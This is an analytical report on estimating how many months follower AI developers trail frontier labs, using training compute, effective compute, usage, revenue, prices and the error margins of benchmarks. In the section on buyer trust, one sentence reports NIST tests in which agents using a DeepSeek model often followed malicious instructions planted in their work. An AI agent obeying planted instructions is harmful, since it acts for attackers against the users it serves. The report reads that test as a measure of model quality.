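Compute also affects what a developer can do next, since the chips that trained one model can train another. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. A company may look far behind between releases while it buys chips for its next model.

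### How outsiders estimate it

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the model's size and the amount of training data, which is enough for a good estimate:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these three numbers gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only the parameters used.

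Closed developers rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders look at the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Leaked data reported by Transformer suggest that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform up to 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so 95 days at 30–50% utilisation gives between 1.9 and 3.2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25.

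Less is known about GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation and about 10^15 operations a second per chip, the total is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations, a 4.6-fold range.

Epoch's list has a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, an estimate based on the model's benchmark scores. In this third method, researchers plot scores against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that would explain another model's scores. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method also can't be used to check a lead in capability, because any model with high scores gets a high compute estimate.

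Epoch AI labels each estimate of training compute by how far off it might be. It is 90% confident that a "Confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, a "Likely" estimate within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" estimate within a factor of about 30. It warns that speculative estimates may rest on partial information about hardware, benchmark scores or leaks.

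### From a ratio of compute to a lag

If compute at the frontier grows by a steady factor each year, a ratio between two models' compute corresponds to a length of time:

compute lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 lists 6.6 × 10^25 training operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, a ratio of 11. Epoch's latest estimate is that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, an 11-fold increase takes about 18 months.

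| Follower and leader | Ratio of compute | Lag at 4× a year | Lag at 5× a year | Lag at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 behind GPT-5 | 11 | 21 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind GPT-5 | 6.8 | 17 months | 14 months | 13 months |
| Kimi K2.5 behind Grok 4 | 86 | 39 months | 33 months | 30 months |

But Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 ECI points to GPT-5's 150.0, came out only 173 days after GPT-5, about a third of the compute lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute lag is also much longer than the two to eight months people have estimated from its scores, and that compute lag is measured from a model that was already more than eight months old.

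Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute "speculative" and its estimate of Kimi's "likely". If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% range for the ratio of GPT-5's compute to Kimi's is about 0.2 to 700, which puts the compute lag between minus 13 months and four years. OpenAI has far greater resources, so a negative lag is less plausible than these labels imply, but 18 months is still only a central guess.

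Comparing training compute can also show a large lag between models of similar capability. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, over seven times as much compute as GPT-5, so xAI led on this measure in the summer of 2025. Kimi K2.5 has a compute lag of 33 months behind Grok 4, even though its ECI score is slightly higher than Grok 4's 147.4.

The growth rate describes the models with the most compute, which are often not the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the top-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Looking up when a leading model first used as much compute as a follower's model avoids the growth rate, but makes the compute lag even longer. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which came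 out 34 months later and scored 22 points higher.

Growth in training compute may also slow down, and the same ratio would then mean a longer lag. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a ratio of 11 would mean a lag of 23 months instead of 18.

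In 2024, the lags measured by compute and by capability were much closer. Epoch reported that year that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4, according to TIME. By Epoch's figures, Llama used 1.8 times GPT-4's compute, and no earlier open-weight model on its list had used as much as GPT-4. So open-weight models caught up with GPT-4 in compute and capability with the same model. A year and a half later, Kimi K2.5 far surpassed GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute.

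### How much more compute the follower would need

A ratio of compute treats every operation as equally productive, whoever performs it. Compute equivalence instead asks how many times its current compute the follower would need, using its own methods, to match the leader's score:

factor needed = 10^(score gap ÷ points gained per tenfold increase in compute)

The points gained per tenfold increase have to come from models that differ in size but not much in method. Epoch's table contains a few such pairs from 2023:

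| Models | Compute of each | ECI of each | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B and 70B | 1.6 and 8.1 × 10^23 | 105.3 and 113.1 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 1.0 and 2.5 × 10^23 | 106.5 and 112.4 | 15 |
| Yi 6B and 34B | 1.3 and 6.1 × 10^23 | 104.1 and 117.4 | 20 |

When Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score, 154.2 points, 6 more than Kimi. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 11 points, Moonshot would have needed 3.4 times as much compute to close that gap. If it adds 20 points, Moonshot would have needed only twice as much. With compute growing fivefold a year, this increase would take five to nine months, close to the lags calculated from scores.

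This calculation doesn't use the leader's compute, which helps when the leader keeps it secret. But it does use benchmark scores, and the main reason for counting operations was to avoid them. The number of points per tenfold increase in compute is also uncertain, because the models in the three pairs are much weaker than Kimi and their scores have margins of error of several points. To estimate gains in efficiency, Ho and colleagues used a similar number, derived from 12 Llama models, and they attribute much of the uncertainty in their results to it.

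By the same method, Moonshot would have needed 1.2 to 1.4 times the compute it used for Kimi, or 7 to 8 × 10^24 operations, to reach GPT-5's 150 points. That is an eighth or a ninth of GPT-5's estimated total.

### Effective compute

Researchers account for such differences with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over a reference method. A model trained with 10^25 operations, using methods four times as efficient as the reference, has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25.

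The simplest way to estimate the gain is to choose a level of performance and record how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition model, and found that the compute needed to match it halved every 16 months. This rate depends on the level chosen, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculated that it might vary about tenfold between an easy level and a difficult one. Old methods can reach an easy level with enough compute, so better methods save less there.

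The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *All articles*, better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. From 2012 to 2023, this was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 22,000.

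Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind that number. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. The components they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and inventions described in other research explained less than another tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

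Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they could explain a total 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

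Effective compute depends on the reference method whenever efficiency gains vary with scale. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both use transformers. If transformers are 29 times as efficient as LSTMs at the leader's scale but only 8 times as efficient at the follower's, the leader has 36 times the follower's effective compute measured in LSTM terms, but ten times measured in transformer terms. Gundlach and colleagues rely on small experiments and long extrapolations, so their totals could be well off, but the dependence on the reference method doesn't require those totals to be accurate.

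More recent models give higher and less certain rates. Ho and colleagues' 2025 work on the Epoch index directly estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. The results range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and the researchers consider this method quite unreliable. It also combines improvements in methods at the frontier with followers' progress in reaching a level already shown to be possible with less compute. Only the rate of followers' progress indicates how soon a follower with little compute can match a given leader.

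### Why Kimi K2.5 needed so little

Kimi appears to have been eight or nine times as efficient as GPT-5, partly because it came 173 days later. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3 if it falls tenfold a year, or 1.7 if it falls threefold a year. These rates leave a factor of about three to five unexplained. At the extreme rate of 400-fold a year, the 173 days would explain the whole advantage.

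An error in the estimate for GPT-5 could explain the rest. If OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 operations, which is well within Epoch's margin of error, a tenfold yearly improvement would be enough. Kimi's scores may also overstate its general ability, since Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

Moonshot may have used better methods. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who says that Chinese laboratories found a way to make attention about ten times more efficient. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each piece of text to all the others. Burke thinks a shortage of chips pushed the laboratories to look for more efficient methods.

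The follower may also have copied the leaders' ideas or trained on their models' output. In September 2026, US agencies accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of training on the output of leaders' models, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that Moonshot's Kimi owes much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

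Anson Ho weighs these explanations in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 Epoch AI essay on companies with about a tenth of their rivals' compute. He points out that a more efficient method narrows the gap only if the company with less compute gains more from it. If both companies become three times as efficient, one still has ten times the other's effective compute.

Ho doubts that companies with little compute invent better methods faster, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and richer companies can pay researchers more. Copying can be quick, as when academics came fairly close to matching DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, using about half the compute. But richer companies copy too, especially from open models. Training on a leader's output gives followers a clearer advantage, and Ho's tentative guess is that it cuts the compute needed several-fold,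 but not tenfold.

Ho concludes that a company with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully keep up at the frontier. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched a model that was almost six months old but was 6 points short of the best one, so it doesn't contradict him. His conclusion is also about a company's whole computing budget, whereas the ratio between Kimi and GPT-5 covers only their training runs.

### What the training run leaves out

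Leading laboratories spend most of their research computing budgets on experiments, which don't count towards any model's training compute. Epoch thinks that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Comparing only the training runs would make it look as if OpenAI's use of computing for research had shrunk.

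Reinforcement learning allowed GPT-5 to be better with less compute. In this method, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, as for all later training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques then let them cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. An operation of reinforcement learning therefore improved the model far more than an operation of pre-training, but both count equally toward total training compute.

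It isn't always clear which operations to count towards a model's training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model could reasonably count towards both. Developers also train small models with extra compute because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models had 20 times as much training data per parameter as they would under the 2022 rule for getting the most out of a training budget. A small model trained this way can have more training compute than a larger one without being more capable.

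Reasoning models also use a lot of compute to answer questions. If two companies train equally good models with equal compute, and one lets its model work ten times as long on each problem, that model will usually score higher on hard tests, even though the lag in training compute is zero. Epoch AI has calculated that developers who can trade one kind of compute for the other should use similar amounts for training and for answering. A comparison of training compute could then leave out about half of the total.

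Outsiders often can't compare the training compute of the leading models of 2026. Epoch's May table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

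## Usage, revenue and price as signs of who leads

Developers can keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can see much of what customers buy. An insurer can run two models on last month's claims, check which one makes fewer mistakes, and pay for the one it prefers. Economists call a preference shown this way a revealed preference. Because buyers' work differs, a developer can't easily train a model for their tests in advance. Buyers also lose money if they choose wrongly, so they have more reason to be careful than people voting on Arena.

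Buyers may therefore notice differences that benchmarks miss. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks but was no better to work with, because Anthropic had built better software around its model. They also prefer Claude Fable 5 to the open-weight Kimi K3 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher in their tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) claims more generally that closed models tend to be more useful than open-weight models with similar scores, especially to people who keep giving them new kinds of problems. If that is right, lags calculated from benchmarks are too short.

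A purchase is good evidence that one model is more capable than another only if the buyer has access to both, has tried both, and can tell which result is better. Switching must also take little money or effort, and the prices must be equal or the comparison must account for the difference. Even then, the buyer is judging a whole product, including the software around the model.

### What each indicator counts

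OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection and publishes how many tokens each model processes. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a total of 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November. Six of the top nine models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion. Models outside the top nine processed the remaining 80 trillion, so these figures show only that Chinese models had at least 53% of the total.

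OpenRouter doesn't count tokens that customers buy directly from developers or through cloud platforms, or use of chatbot apps. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, calls these tokens a representative cross-section of use, which is doubtful. Fireworks, a company that hosts models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues, while OpenRouter was still averaging 30 trillion in late November. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5%, as Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* notes, so it benefits when developers use its ranking to choose which model to try.

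Revenue covers far more of the market. Anthropic's was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its annual run rate was $81 billion on 31 October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic calculates this rate by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees. One strong month therefore raises the rate a lot. Multiplying the third quarter's revenue by four gives only $68 billion. Anthropic published these numbers in a filing for a share sale, when it had good reason to want them to be high.

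Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion and gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's models equal capability scores. But the companies may count revenue differently. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its revenue look larger compared with companies that report net. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer's revenue is $100 gross or $80 net. Anthropic's revenue lead would disappear if 14% of its run rate were money that OpenAI wouldn't count. The companies also sell to different customers. InterCapital, an investment firm, estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whereas most of OpenAI's comes from consumers.

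Ramp, which provides payment cards and invoice services to American companies, publishes data on what its customers buy. In October, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026). A company with one subscription counts the same in these percentages as one that spends millions, although 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a change in one customer's spending could change Anthropic's revenue without visibly changing Ramp's percentages.

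Surveys rely on what companies say they use rather than on observed payments. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization used AI, with Ramp's September figure of 55.9%, which comes from payment data. McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries, often worked for very large organizations, and could report AI use that their organization hadn't paid for. Some surveys come from investors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a survey of 495 American business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic. Menlo's shares are worth more if buyers believe Anthropic leads, so its choice of questions and respondents needs more scrutiny than Ramp's payment records.

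Downloads measure interest only in open-weight models, because closed models can't be downloaded. Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8% in the year to August 2025, according to BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (2026), which credits Stanford HAI. Downloads also don't show how much a model is used, since one copy may serve a million people or none.

The last indicator is the price a leader can charge. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的token账单终于藏不住了* (2026). From 30 July, OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) reports that in Ramp's July data, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of tokens and 11.4% of spending, and Sol for 25% and 23%. Fable's customers therefore paid about twice as much per token as Sol's. Any company can set a high price,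 so the premium is informative only when considered with how much customers buy at that price.

### Different leaders in tokens, customers and dollars

| Measure | First | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 | DeepSeek's two top models, 80 trillion | Three American models in the top nine, 19 trillion |
| Run rate, October–November 2026 | Anthropic, $81 billion | OpenAI, about $70 billion |
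| Share of Ramp's customers paying, October 2026 | Anthropic, 44.8% | OpenAI, 40.6% |
| Share of Ramp's token spending on one model, July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 23% | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 11.4% |
| Share of downloads, year to August 2025 | Chinese models, 17.1% | American models, 15.8% |

Prices explain much of the difference between the first two rows. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that tokens from premium developers cost 10 to 30 times as much as those from others. If that were true of the models in OpenRouter's top nine, the American ones would have brought in 1.7 to 5.2 times as much money as the Chinese ones, from about a sixth as many tokens. The real ratio could be lower, because American companies sell cheap models too. The venture capitalist Tunguz lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at a twenty-fifth of the price of Sol.

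Token use and spending also grow at different rates. Between early January and mid-November 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed.

### How a weaker model gains share

Suppose a leader's model completes 90% of tasks and costs $1 per task, and a follower's completes 80% and costs 90 cents. If a completed task is worth V dollars to the buyer, the average gain per task is 0.9V − 1 with the leader's model and 0.8V − 0.9 with the follower's. The leader's model is the better choice for any task worth more than $1. A company with 100 tasks worth $50 each and 900 worth $2 each will use the leader's model for all of them.

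Now the follower cuts its price to 10 cents. The leader is then the better choice only for tasks worth more than $9, so the 900 tasks worth less go to the follower. The follower's share of tasks rises from zero to 90%, although neither model has changed. The leader still earns more, $100 against $90. If the follower's model uses three times as many tokens per task, its share of tokens is 96%.

The follower could also have gained share by improving. With a 90% success rate at its old price of 90 cents, it would have won every task. Someone who sees only the follower's growing share can't tell whether it became better or cheaper. Knowing the prices helps, because a buyer who still pays the leader $1 must think a completed task is worth at least $9.

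The real market somewhat resembles this example. Using OpenRouter data from 2025, Tunguz (2025) found that even very large price differences didn't shift all demand to cheaper models, and that closed developers could still charge more for critical work. Interconnects expects open-weight models to gain share mainly in repetitive automation.

Token prices can also mislead, because some models need more tokens or more attempts to do the same work. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. NIST is hardly neutral on this question, since the announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", but testers can repeat the cost comparison.

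### Other reasons to choose a model

Many people use whatever model comes with software they already have. Only 6.2% of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in July, but IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) notes that Ramp's figures don't fully count companies that get Google's AI through its Workspace office software. Workspace users may never have compared Google's AI with other models.

Switching to a better model still takes work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists migration cost, familiarity and the testing a customer has already done among the influences on demand for open-weight models. In August, OpenRouter reported that many users who had tried two GPT-5.6 models at a discount kept using them after the discount ended. These users may have liked the models or not wanted to switch again. Most of the increase in use after the discount came from a few very large users.

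Switching models is much easier on OpenRouter than elsewhere, and *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps there commonly use several models at once. Usage there should therefore shift quickly toward a better model. But easy switching probably attracts customers who care more than most about price, which makes their choices less representative of other buyers.

Rules about data can exclude a model before anyone compares its answers. In a survey of 1,411 developers published by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, and only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough. Developers of closed models offer ready-made compliance packages, but their terms can put customers off, as Fable 5's rules on data retention did.

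Governments also restrict what people can buy. A government order made Fable 5 unavailable for a time, and it returned on 1 July. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so a Chinese company's use of DeepSeek doesn't show that it prefers DeepSeek to Claude. Restricted access can't explain all of Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter, because American companies there also sent about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models in July, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

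Some buyers don't trust a model even if it scores well. In NIST's tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Resistance to such attacks is part of a model's quality, but most capability indices leave it out. A buyer may also avoid a model because of the country it comes from, which doesn't affect what the model can do.

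Usage is also a weaker sign of quality when it is free, because a person who pays nothing gives up little by choosing a mediocre model. Parekh notes that most of the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every day use it for free. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) reports that Space Bunny Alpha, a model from an anonymous developer, reached third place on OpenRouter in less than a week, with nearly 14 trillion tokens. Users could not have chosen it for its brand, but developers often offer anonymous test models free of charge, and if this one was free, its popularity is weak evidence of quality.

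### Whether usage follows capability

If buyers mostly chose the most capable model, a new leader should gain customers soon after its release. Fradkin found that the use of new models rises fast and levels off within weeks, so buyers have time to adopt a new leader.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is the best example of a strong model followed by a surge in sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of the year to more than three times that by the end of March 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents reached a critical threshold of usefulness around the time of the model's release. It describes the same pattern in the launch of ChatGPT, which raised OpenAI's revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to an annualized $1 billion in 2023. In both cases the new product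 made a kind of work practical for many more people, which is a larger change than a gain of a few points on a capability index.

Claude Fable 5 did not have the same effect. It was the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' index in June 2026, but Ramp's customers spent less on it in July than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports of the same data differ on how much less. The percentages above imply about half as much, and IT之家 puts it at 75%. The government order, several price changes and the cheaper rival could all have reduced spending on Fable 5. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, although its revenue was 47% higher than in the second.

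Claude Opus 5.5 led the same index in October. Yet *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that it was only eighth by tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October. Later that month, *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports, DeepSeek's new V4.1-Flash-1017 went straight to first place with 33.6 trillion tokens. Usage shifted within days, but towards a model from DeepSeek's cheaper Flash line.

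Spending follows capability more closely than token use does. In October, four closed model families from Anthropic and OpenAI (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) received 69.5% of the spending that Kharazian tracks, up from 67.7% in September, while the average price of a token fell by 21%. If buyers had thought that cheap open-weight models were as good for all their work, that share should have fallen. Some buyers may not have switched yet, but most of this money comes from engineering teams, which can test the alternatives better than most buyers can.

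### From usage to months

Market share can't be used like a benchmark score to measure how far behind in time a follower is, because shares always add up to 100% and a company can lose share while its models improve. DeepSeek's two leading models had 38% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, but finding when an American company last had 38% wouldn't show when its models were as capable as DeepSeek's.

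Revenue can be used to measure a lead in months. OpenAI's run rate in late November was about $70 billion, close to the $71 billion that Ehsan calculates for Anthropic on 30 September, so OpenAI was about two months behind. By the same measure, Anthropic was at least four months behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, because its run rate was $9 billion in December and OpenAI's was already $13 billion in August. But by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5, which METR had estimated to have a longer time horizon than OpenAI's best model. The revenue from Opus 4.5 came in the following months, so a lag in revenue partly reflects how good a company's models were some time earlier.

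Spending on one kind of task would be more useful, because it could show when customers begin to give a follower the work they used to give the leader. OpenRouter already ranks models for each task by their share of spending. The time between customers starting to use the leader's model for a task and starting to use the follower's would still include any difference in how long they take to adopt the two models, just as a lag between releases includes any difference in how long the companies hold their models back.

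The open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks after 4.8 months. If customers needed one month to adopt Opus for coding and three months to adopt Kimi, the lag in usage would be two months longer, or 6.8 months. A much longer lag would suggest either that the benchmarks overstated Kimi's ability or that something else, such as compliance rules, was keeping customers away. Interviews with those customers could help show which.

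## How precise an estimated lag can be

Many published lags differ by only two or three months. In June 2026, yaroslavvb estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the best closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. The difference between these figures may come from the methods or from chance. We can't tell which without knowing how large the error in each figure is, and most published lags don't include an error estimate.

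### The error in a single score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. A different set of equally good questions would give the same model a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score p on n questions, each answered once, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 90% on 200 questions, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, to either side of the score.

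The difference between two models' scores has a larger error than either score alone, because both scores vary. If each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.0 points, and the 95% interval is about 6 points either way.

CAISI publishes standard errors with its scores. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% with a standard error of 1.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4% with a standard error of 2.1. The difference is 5.1 points, plus or minus 5.1, so the true difference could be as small as zero. The standard errors are larger on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, at 2.6 and 5.4, but GPT-5.5's lead of 34 points, plus or minus 12, is too large for chance to explain.

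Dividing this error by the frontier's monthly gain converts it into months, as it does for a score gap. An error of 6 points is equivalent to three months if the frontier gains 2 points a month, or six months if it gains 1. So a single benchmark of 200 questions usually can't show whether a follower is three months behind or five.

### Comparing models question by question

The calculation above treats the two scores as if the models had answered different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question instead, which reduces the error without further testing.

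Suppose a leader answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and a follower answers 168, a lead of 6 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives the lead an interval of 6.6 points either way, so it could be chance. But both models got 162 of the questions right and 14 wrong, so they differed on only 24. The leader alone was right on 18 of those, and the follower alone on 6. The standard error calculated from the differences on each question is 2.4 points, which gives an interval of 4.7 points either way, so the 6-point lead is too large to attribute to chance.

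Pairing works because models tend to find the same questions hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. It found, as a rule of thumb, that when each model answers each question once, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 times as large.

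Averaging several attempts at each question reduces the part of a score's error that comes from variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, 16 attempts per question cut the score's standard error by 39%, and even unlimited attempts would cut it by only 42%. Epoch runs GPQA Diamond 16 times, so more runs should reduce the error only slightly further.

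Wang found that in comparisons between two models, the variation between attempts usually matters more than the choice of questions. Averaging therefore helps most when combined with pairing, as on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| How the two models are compared | Smallest difference that chance is unlikely to explain |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one attempt | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many attempts | 8 points |
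| Question by question, one attempt | 8 points |
| Question by question, many attempts | 2 to 4 points |

Some testers report only how much a score varies between runs of the same questions. Wang calls this incorrect for Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, because it leaves out the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen. A lag is supposed to describe how capable the models are in general, so its margin of error has to include that variation. The variation between runs would be enough only for someone who cared about just those tasks.

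Related questions give less information than the same number of independent ones. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that the correct standard error was almost twice what the simple formula gives for MGSM, and three times what it gives for a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Miller also calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a tester needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reports that even a few thousand questions are often too few to confirm a 2-point difference.

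### How Epoch estimated the lag in May 2026

A capability index uses results from many benchmarks, so its errors should be smaller relative to the gaps it measures. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate shows how error in the scores affects the estimated lag.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date, and Epoch averaged the daily lags.

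To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch used a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the data that happened to be available. Epoch repeatedly drew a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, so that some scores appeared several times and others not at all, and refitted the index to each set. If the open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these versions of the index, Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up.

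The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch had required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows why the rule matters so much. It had 151.6 points, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Its lag depends on which closed model it counts as having matched:

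| Best closed model matched | ECI score | Interval | Date a better closed model came out | Kimi's lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 | 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 150.2–162.8 | 5 February 2026 | 74 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 153.1–164.2 | 19 February 2026 | 60 days |
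| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 5 March 2026 | 46 days |

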